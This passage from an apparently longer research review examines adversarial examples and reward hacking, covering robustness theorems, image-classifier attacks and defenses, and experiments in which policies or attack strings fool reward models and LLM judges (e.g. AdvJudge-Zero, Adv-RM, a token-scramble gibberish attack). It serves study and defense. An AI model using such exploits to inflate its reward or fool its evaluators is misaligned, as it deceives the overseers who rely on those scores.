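However, Shafahi and Fawzi and their colleagues count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently, even if people would also label it differently. If a small change turns a picture of a 4 into a real 9, it counts even though the new label is correct. Fawzi and colleagues assume that images come from a smooth generator with many random inputs, and they point out that if this held for natural images, small changes would fool people too, on any task. So if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from such a generator. The theorem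 could then be read as evidence about what images are like rather than evidence that classifiers must fail.

### Accuracy against robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a very accurate classifier has to be fragile. The label is either +1 or −1. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ other features is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted very slightly toward the label.

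Each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but their average predicts the label well. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn the shift into −0.03, and the sign is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

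If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs, it is right on at most $19\delta$ of the inputs after the adversary has changed them. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right on at most 19% of the changed inputs, and one with 96% on at most 76%. More data doesn't raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself. Robust classifiers are still possible, since one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the adversary, but the theorem shows a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

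Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that standard image datasets don't resemble this task. After setting aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, they measured how close images of different classes come to each other, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
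|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

Suppose every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is then perfectly accurate, and no change smaller than $r$ can fool it, because the changed input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. In all four datasets, $r$ (the last column) is larger than the usual attack. The same argument works for the concentric spheres, which are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier resists any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer's theorem about the same data is consistent with this because it covers only classifiers that make mistakes.

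Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, while their theorem covers every image a class could contain. Very similar images from different classes may exist but be too rare to show up in a test set. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires knowing the full extent of every class, which no finite dataset provides. Their result means a trade-off isn't built into these tasks, but it doesn't show how to train the classifier.

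Training a robust classifier could be much harder than showing that one exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proposes that finding a robust classifier may take too much computation, even where there is enough data. It also discusses a task in which one example is enough to learn an ordinary classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the dimension. With a million dimensions that is about a thousand examples, ignoring constants, which is many more than one but not impossible to collect.

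### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A model's *Lipschitz constant* is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. A model with a small constant is hard to fool with small changes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness of this kind takes a lot of parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

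$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A million parameters may be enough to fit a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, but the model's Lipschitz constant would be about 32. Reducing it to about 1 would take a billion parameters.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters whose values aren't enormous, and data that satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its average. A smooth fit is possible with enough parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke construct one that fits every example with $n(d+1)$ parameters. They estimate that robust models for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained for robustness at the time had between 100 million and a billion. They call this estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right number of dimensions for real photographs.

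*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a weaker limit of about $\sqrt{n/p}$, which no longer grows with the dimension. It also proves a limit of about $n^{1/d}$ for a model of any size. With 14 million examples in 1,000 dimensions, that limit is 1.02, so it matters only when there are extremely many examples relative to the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended the law to the losses commonly used to train classifiers.

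Reward models learn from noisy labels, but the law doesn't apply if developers stop training before the model starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a possible way around their result.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly clarified when the older theorems apply. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) starts from a known result that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the probability of at least one class lies in a small region. When classes are concentrated like this, the impossibility theorems no longer apply, but a robust classifier may still not exist because the small regions could be too close together.

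*Concave Certificates* (2026) shows that a classifier is robust on a finite dataset if and only if the data are concentrated in a sense that depends on both the classifier and the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples, because real images may lie near a much lower-dimensional surface and the usual measures of distance don't match human perception.

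*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) makes its assumption about the classifier instead of the data. It covers convolutional networks, a common design for images, with random parameters. Developers train their networks, so the result doesn't settle whether those must have adversarial inputs.

### From the nearest mistake to the highest score

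These theorems apply only partly to reward models. They show how close an input is to the nearest mistake, but policy optimization searches for the highest score anywhere, and small errors do little harm in that search.

A reward model that is robust near its data can still make large errors farther away. Suppose its score and the true quality each change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the score is exactly right for one answer. At a distance of 0.1 from that answer, the error is at most 0.2, but at a distance of 10 it could be as large as 20. Smoothness also isn't always desirable for text, because adding the word "not" can make a correct answer false, and an accurate score should then change sharply.

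*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when it is safe to optimize a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns a lower true reward.

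The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, whereas a language model chooses its answers at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every such random policy is available, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. To see why, suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Proxy score |
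|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly, but a policy change that raises the proxy score can still lower the true quality. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time has a true quality and a proxy score of 1.5. Switching to a policy that always writes B raises the proxy score to 2 and lowers the true quality to 1.

This standard is very strict, since a policy that fully optimized the proxy would always write C, the best answer. Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about the path training takes, and they acknowledge that their definitions are conservative. A proxy that fails their test might still be safe with high probability or under limited optimization. They also proved that any finite set of policies allows at least one nontrivial unhackable pair, although it may not be useful.

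*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what developers worry about. A proxy that correlates with the true reward on a starting policy's behavior counts as hackable only if optimizing it produces a policy worse than the starting one. The three-answer proxy isn't hackable under this definition, because C is at least as good as anything a policy could start with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy with human feedback and proves, in its own setting, that the corrected reward isn't hackable in this weaker sense.

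### Why a low average error isn't enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the case closest to RLHF, in which a policy optimizes a reward model that has a low average error on its data. They measured the damage by *regret*, how far the policy falls short of the best possible policy as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

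Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a quality of 1 and one bad answer has a quality of 0. The bad answer makes up one in 10,000 answers in the data. The reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives the bad one 1.1. Its average error is 1.1 divided by 10,000, or 0.00011, which would look excellent in testing. But the bad answer has the highest score, so a fully optimized policy always writes it, and the regret is 1, the largest possible. Making the bad answer rarer in the data lowers the average error but leaves the regret the same.

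Fluri and colleagues proved that, however low the average error, there are realistic data distributions for which some reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. They found similar problems when the developer adds a penalty such as the KL penalty.

They also proved that a low enough average error does ensure low regret if the data cover every possible answer. For a single prompt, this follows from the earlier inequality, by which the highest-scoring answer is worse than the best one by at most the difference between their errors. If each answer makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the data, the errors on any two answers add up to at most the average error divided by $p$. With three equally common answers and an average error of 0.1, the highest-scoring answer is therefore at most 0.3 worse than the best.

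The guarantee becomes useless as the number of answers grows. There are $10^{10{,}461}$ possible answers of 2,048 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of $10^{-10{,}461}$ or less, and the average error would have to be smaller than that. No test could measure an error that small, and no training method could be expected to reach it.

These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low average error can have a disastrous highest-scoring answer. They didn't prove that training on human comparisons tends to produce such a model rather than one of the many harmless models with the same error, or that a policy would find the answer. Skalse's result has a similar limit, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even a single pair of policies in the wrong order.

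A low average error therefore does not, by itself, rule out adversarial inputs. Proofs that they must exist need extra assumptions, such as that the classes are widely spread, or that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and the classifier makes some mistakes. Nobody has shown that human preferences over text satisfy assumptions like these, and a reward model that matched those preferences exactly would have no adversarial inputs.

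## What attacks on image classifiers show

None of the theorems proves that a particular trained system has adversarial inputs, so whether it has them is partly an empirical question. Researchers have attacked image classifiers for longer than most other learned systems, and they have found adversarial inputs for nearly all of these classifiers.

### The first attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. They searched with the gradient, which measures how the network's output changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. They found such a change for every image and network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labeled altered versions of a set of randomly chosen photographs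 "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. The researchers concluded that adversarial images lie in small pockets that random sampling would rarely hit. Other networks also misclassified some of the images. A smaller digit network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for another network, but none of the images with a larger amount of random noise.

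Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, soon explained with two colleagues why tiny changes have such large effects. Their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss that training reduces. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction of change in each pixel that would raise the loss, and the attack changes each pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. In the best-known example, a network labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, the network labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though people could see no difference.

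Goodfellow's explanation is that many small effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by a weight and sums the results, and all the weights have the same size $m$. Changing every value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by about $1{,}054m$. Changing each value by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the sum by only $2.7m$, because most of the changes cancel. Linear classifiers are therefore vulnerable too, so depth alone can't be the cause.

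These attackers start from a real photograph and can use the network's gradient, while a policy in training usually has only the score. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran a search closer to the policy's situation, randomly altering a population of images and keeping whichever scored highest for each label. Within 50 generations they had unrecognizable patterns that a digit classifier labeled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

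The same search was harder on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When the program altered pixels one by one, the classifier's median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations. When it altered images made of regular shapes and textures, the median reached 88% after 5,000. High-scoring nonsense images existed in both cases, but how easily the search found them depended on the kind of image it could produce.

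### What defenses achieve

The main defense is adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with formalizing it as a minimization around a maximization:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ that does the most damage without altering any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce that damage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the standard $\epsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

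Researchers overestimated many early defenses because they tested them with weak attacks. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, accuracy was often more than 10 percentage points lower than published. Most comparisons now use AutoAttack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones on the same datasets. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly without an attack, but ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers get almost no images right under attack.

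| Dataset and largest pixel change | Best ordinary model, no attack | Ten most robust models, no attack (mean) | All robust models, under attack (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.65% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 74.87% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | 77.94% | 46.69% |

Part of the gap in ordinary accuracy comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel compared each ImageNet model with an undefended model of the same or nearly the same design, the average gap fell from 17.9 points to 8.5. The defended CIFAR-10 models are a clear improvement on the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of 2017, which classified only about 46% of images correctly under attack. The defended models date from 2024 at the latest, so newer ones may do better.

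The protection weakens quickly outside the conditions of the test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network trained with a standard form of adversarial training had 46.95% accuracy at 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely better than guessing. *Auto-ART* also describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy was below random guessing when only the worst result for each model was counted.

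### Why classifiers have these inputs

Szegedy and colleagues called adversarial images blind spots in the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that they come largely from patterns in the data that people can't see but that do predict the label. They called these patterns non-robust features. In their account, a classifier trained only for accuracy will use these features, and a small change to the image can reverse them.

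"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers picked a random wrong label for each training image and changed the image imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label. They kept the wrong label, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

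In a stricter version, the wrong label depended on the right one, so that every dog was labeled "horse", for example. A classifier that learned the visible content would call normal dogs horses and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier labeled 43.7% of normal photographs correctly, so it must have learned mostly from the invisible changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which supported the same account. They built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. A classifier trained normally on these images was somewhat robust to adversarial inputs.

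On this account, adversarial images transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns that people can't see. The account also implies that high accuracy on held-out examples doesn't show that a learned objective judges by the features people care about. A reward model could predict people's choices well from cues they would reject if they noticed them.

Non-robust features exist, but they don't explain every adversarial image. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled one network without transferring to others. A new classifier trained on these images with their wrong labels learned almost nothing about normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial samples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

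*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. Ilyas and colleagues extracted these features, which people can't see, from classifiers trained on labels and then used them to train more classifiers of the same sort. In the 2023 paper, the features were much less useful for other ways of learning, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, while features visible to people remained useful. Non-robust features may therefore be more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training than general facts about what dogs look like.

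Another explanation for adversarial examples is the way networks store what they learn. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Small changes to many overlapping features can then add up to a large false signal for another feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The result fits their explanation but doesn't show that superposition causes ResNet18's vulnerability.

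The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. On artificial data with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those. Making networks larger might reduce the vulnerability by itself if the cause is mostly overlap, but if the cause is mostly misleading cues in the data, a larger network may learn more of them.

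### Whether people have adversarial inputs

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that people might have adversarial inputs too, but that they are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can read a brain's parameters. Several studies have looked for them.

In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people images altered in ways that fooled a group of image networks. People saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same changes added upside down, so the specific pattern mattered and not just the added clutter. The changes were several times larger than those in the standard CIFAR-10 test, and people had little time to inspect the images carefully.

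A 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat, whatever the photograph actually showed. They picked the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness steps. But they showed only a slight preference in a forced choice, which is a much weaker error than a classifier labeling a panda a gibbon with near-total confidence.

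Larger changes to an image can affect people more strongly. In 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to design changes that often led people to see a different category, even though the changes were small compared with the usual difference between two photographs. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect on people, which suggests that adversarially trained networks rely on features closer to the ones people use.

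In 2022, Chong Guo and colleagues measured individual neurons in the visual system of monkeys and found them about as sensitive to adversarial changes to images as the units of adversarially trained networks. The monkeys themselves could be more robust, because their judgments draw on many neurons.

In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much accuracy under attack adversarial training could achieve on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extended the trends, which flattened out at about 90%. In a small test, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks change the tiny images so much that the original label no longer fits. If so, about 15 of the 25 points by which the best model falls short of perfect accuracy are clear errors.

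These experiments suggest that a person looking carefully is much harder to fool with small changes to an image than an ordinary classifier is. They provide little evidence about persuasive writing, which works on people in other ways.

### What maximizing a classifier produces

The image experiments most similar to policy optimization search for the highest-scoring image without starting from a particular photograph. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient upward from random pixels usually produces an image that looks like noise to a person but that the classifier labels with near certainty.

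In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tried the same procedure on an adversarially trained classifier. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the colors and layout typical of a category, then changed it to raise that category's score. People looking at the results could recognize dogs, birds and other objects, although the classifier had only been trained to label pictures. On the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, the ImageNet pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. That score is computed with a learned classifier, so it is weak evidence that the pictures were better than BigGAN's.

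In 2025, Stanislav Fort and Jonathan Whitaker produced recognizable images using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. They did not change the model, which had no adversarial training. Their method represents a picture as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusts all the layers at once to raise the score. It also shifts the picture and adds noise during the search so that fragile patterns score lower. The resulting pictures match the caption, whereas ordinary gradient ascent on models like CLIP produces noise-like patterns.

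CLIP still has adversarial inputs, and an unrestricted search can find them. Fort and Whitaker's search avoided them because it favored broad shapes over fine patterns. Santurkar's team instead changed the classifier, so that a fairly direct search led to sensible pictures. Developers of reward models can likewise either improve the objective or restrict the search, and the image results suggest that both can help. Restricting the search is easier for pictures, because researchers know a lot about how natural images look at different scales, while nobody has an equally simple description of good answers to questions.

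### Whether a learned face is a good face

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used image models to argue that AI systems might learn human values well enough. She was answering Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a system that learned every human value except a dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one pleasant moment forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. She argued that a child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a model trained on many photographs of faces almost never does. She looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found hardly any that were blatantly wrong, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo.

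Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that the generated faces show only that a model can produce more examples of something it has already seen. People will want AI systems to do better than any example, and the obvious way to get that is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest. According to Jenner and Treutlein, the image that a face classifier scores highest is not a face.

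Commenters on Grace's essay also argued about whether this comparison was fair. Grace's defenders pointed out that nobody generates faces by maximizing a classifier's score, and that the most typical output of a face generator is an ordinary face. Critics replied that someone who wants an excellent essay doesn't want the most typical one. One commenter added that an image designed to trigger a person's face detection as strongly as possible might look just as strange.

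Grace is right about how well models can learn a complicated concept from examples. Her analogy is much weaker evidence about what happens when a system searches for the highest score, which is what worried her critics. The critics' claim holds for ordinary classifiers under a direct search, but it is too general, because the images from Santurkar's team and from Fort and Whitaker show that a high-scoring picture can also be recognizable. Recognizability is also a low standard, since anyone can see whether a picture shows a face, but a bad plan can look sensible.

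Grace's example is also closer to reward optimization than either side assumed. The website used a generative adversarial network, whose generator learned to make faces by training against another learned model, the discriminator. This worked because the discriminator kept learning from the generator's latest images. If the developers had frozen the discriminator and kept training the generator, they would probably have got strange images with high scores.

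RLHF lies between sampling and maximizing, because it starts from a model that already writes sensible text and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have trained image generators against learned rewards in the same way, and this tests reward optimization more closely than changing a photograph pixel by pixel does.

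## Whether policy optimization reaches a reward model's adversarial inputs

A reward model can give a nonsense string a top score, but that score doesn't affect a policy that never writes the string. Attacks on classifiers and reward models show that adversarial inputs exist, though a policy may never produce them during training.

### The exploration limit

Reinforcement learning estimates which change to the policy's parameters $\phi$ would raise its average score. For a single prompt, the direction of that change is

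$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)\,\big]$$

where $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y)$ is the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. Nobody can average over every possible answer, so the algorithm samples a few and moves the parameters toward each one in proportion to its score, usually after subtracting the average score of the group. An answer that doesn't turn up in the sample contributes nothing, however high its score would have been.

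Policy optimization samples few answers compared with the number possible. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, sampled 51,200 answers in each of their dialogue runs. If the starting policy writes some overrated answer once in a thousand attempts, a run of that size would produce it about 51 times. If the policy writes it once in a million, the run has only a 5% chance of producing it.

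Sampling one overrated answer by chance also changes the policy less than the answer's score might suggest. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight, no answer's normalized score can exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, even if its raw score was a million. The policy has to sample the overrated answer repeatedly before it becomes common.

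Such an answer is much easier to reach if partial progress toward it raises the score. Suppose an exploit combines ten quirks, each appearing independently in 1% of answers. All ten appear together in an average of one in $10^{20}$ answers. But a run of 51,200 answers contains about 512 examples of each quirk, so if each one raises the score by itself, training can make them all common separately.

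### Sampling, scores and gradients

Best-of-$n$ selection has a stricter limit because the policy never changes. It can only choose from the $n$ samples, so an answer that the policy produces with probability $p$ is selected with probability at most $np$. However, the answer needs to be sampled only once, because best-of-$n$ keeps the highest-scoring sample.

This makes best-of-n a convenient way to study mild optimization. In one informal experiment, a researcher had a weak language model write many solutions to math problems and trained a classifier to tell reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones. The researcher then kept the solution the classifier scored highest. As the number of solutions $n$ grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell.

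The researcher then tried a scorer that was misaligned on purpose. It mostly copied the weak classifier but slightly preferred solutions that a much stronger classifier considered wrong:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,R_{\text{weak}}(y) - \epsilon\,R_{\text{strong}}(y)$$

Suppose one solution scores 5.0 with the weak classifier and 8 with the strong one, and another scores 4.9 and 2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the totals are 3.7 and 4.21, so the worse solution wins although the weak classifier scores the two almost equally. In the experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ greatly reduced the share of correct answers before the weak classifier's score dropped noticeably. The researcher cautioned that best-of-n doesn't reproduce real training and that developers would rarely face a scorer like this one. The result shows how much damage selection can do among answers that a weak evaluator scores nearly the same,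 even when none of them are nonsense.

Gradients through the reward model are more powerful than scores for finding adversarial inputs, because they also cover directions the policy has never tried. For text, attackers can use them to choose which tokens to swap, but the strings they find this way are often ones a policy would never write.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measure how likely a model is to produce a string using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. They report perplexities of $10^6$ to $10^8$ for gradient-based attack strings. A five-token string has a probability of one in $10^{30}$ at a perplexity of a million, compared with one in 100,000 at a perplexity of 10.

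They therefore searched only among likely strings. They targeted language models that act as judges, reading a question, a response and a reference answer and replying "Yes" or "No". For each judge, they found the tokens that the same model was most likely to begin a solution with, built short strings from these, and tested which strings turned a "No" into a "Yes". The strings had perplexities between 1 and 100. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test set, for more than 90% of the wrong responses that the judge had rejected, replacing the response with at least one of the strings produced a "Yes".

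This rate overstates the danger to an ordinary training run, because it counts a success if any of up to several hundred strings works, with the string replacing the whole response. When Li and colleagues kept the wrong solution and added a string at the end, the average success rate was 58.1% for one specialized judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The strings also had high probability under the judge model, but may not under the policy being trained.

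### An attacker trained to find bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning itself as the attack, in a method they call Adv-RM. They trained a policy to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ scores well and a second reward model $R_2$ scores badly. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

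The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's answers. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so once an answer passes the threshold, lowering its $R_2$ score raises the reward about ten times as much as raising its $R_1$ score by the same amount. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 on both models gets a reward of −9, while one that scores 0.5 on $R_1$ and −3 on $R_2$ gets 30.5.

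The attacker thus has a direct incentive to write bad answers, which ordinary RLHF doesn't provide. To measure the effect of this incentive, the researchers compared the attacker with a policy trained only to raise the target's score, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They first ran a synthetic test with a stronger reward model as the gold reward, and counted an attack as successful if the target and the stronger model ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders.

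On 128 prompts from the training set, the ordinary overoptimized policy succeeded on 8.3% and the attacker on 99.3%. On held-out prompts, the rates were 7.6% and 100%. Bukharin and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, requiring the gold reward to fall at least 1.96 standard deviations below its average for the starting policy. The ordinary policy met it on 1% to 3% of prompts, and the attacker on 93% to 100%. The ordinary policy's answers were often good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

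The attack succeeded much less often when the researchers weakened the pressure toward bad answers. Its success rate under the strict criterion fell from 93% to 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

They then attacked three reward models that were among the best on a public benchmark. Four people judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two language models also judged the answers.

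| Target | What the attacker found | Ordinary overoptimization, human judges | Attacker, human judges | Attacker, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Attacker, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | High scores for answers without punctuation | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

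The flaws were specific to each model, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. Even the largest reward model had a flaw that was easy to exploit. Llama 405B rated far fewer attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful than people did, perhaps because it shares weaknesses with a reward model from the same family.

The success rates of ordinary overoptimization are higher here than in the synthetic test, but they use the looser criterion, which a policy can sometimes meet by chance if two answers are similar in quality. Together the results suggest that these reward models have adversarial inputs that reinforcement learning can reach when it is rewarded for moving away from good answers. A policy trained only on the target's score can raise that score by writing slightly better or more heavily formatted answers, and mostly did. The synthetic run lasted 150 steps and the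 runs on real data 240, so the comparison doesn't show what a much longer run would produce.

### A scramble that puts nonsense within reach

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, removed the exploration limit in a different way. Its program swaps the policy's tokens according to a random table that stays fixed throughout training. A policy that writes fluent English therefore always submits gibberish to the reward model, and it can learn which gibberish scores better by varying its English.

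The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Before training, the scrambled answers scored −18.15 on average, and only 1.1% of them outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Training with GRPO raised the average to +43.78, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens, and all 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's. Results were similar against a second reward model, built on Qwen, where nonsense averaged 14.8 and GPT-5's answers averaged 8.1.

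The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its parameters, which is the same kind of information a policy gets in RLHF. But the researchers added the scramble and switched off the KL penalty, and they report no comparison run without the scramble. Their experiment shows that scores rise along a path from low-scoring to high-scoring gibberish, but it doesn't show such a path from fluent answers. A policy that already wrote answers as good as GPT-5's might have to lose about 36 points before it reached the high-scoring gibberish.

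Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against the reward model from that attack in a more ordinary way, with a KL penalty and no scramble. They sampled eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, as Zhang and colleagues did. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a language model judges, rose from 22.9% to 28.4%. An average can hide some bad answers, but a policy that had collapsed into gibberish would not have improved.

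Answer length may have helped too. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues allowed 2,048. In another version of the scramble attack, the nonsense averaged about +7 when cut to 1,792 tokens and passed +30 only at the full 2,048. A policy with a lower limit may therefore have been unable to produce the most highly rated nonsense, even if training had pushed it in that direction.

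### Exploits that ordinary training found unaided

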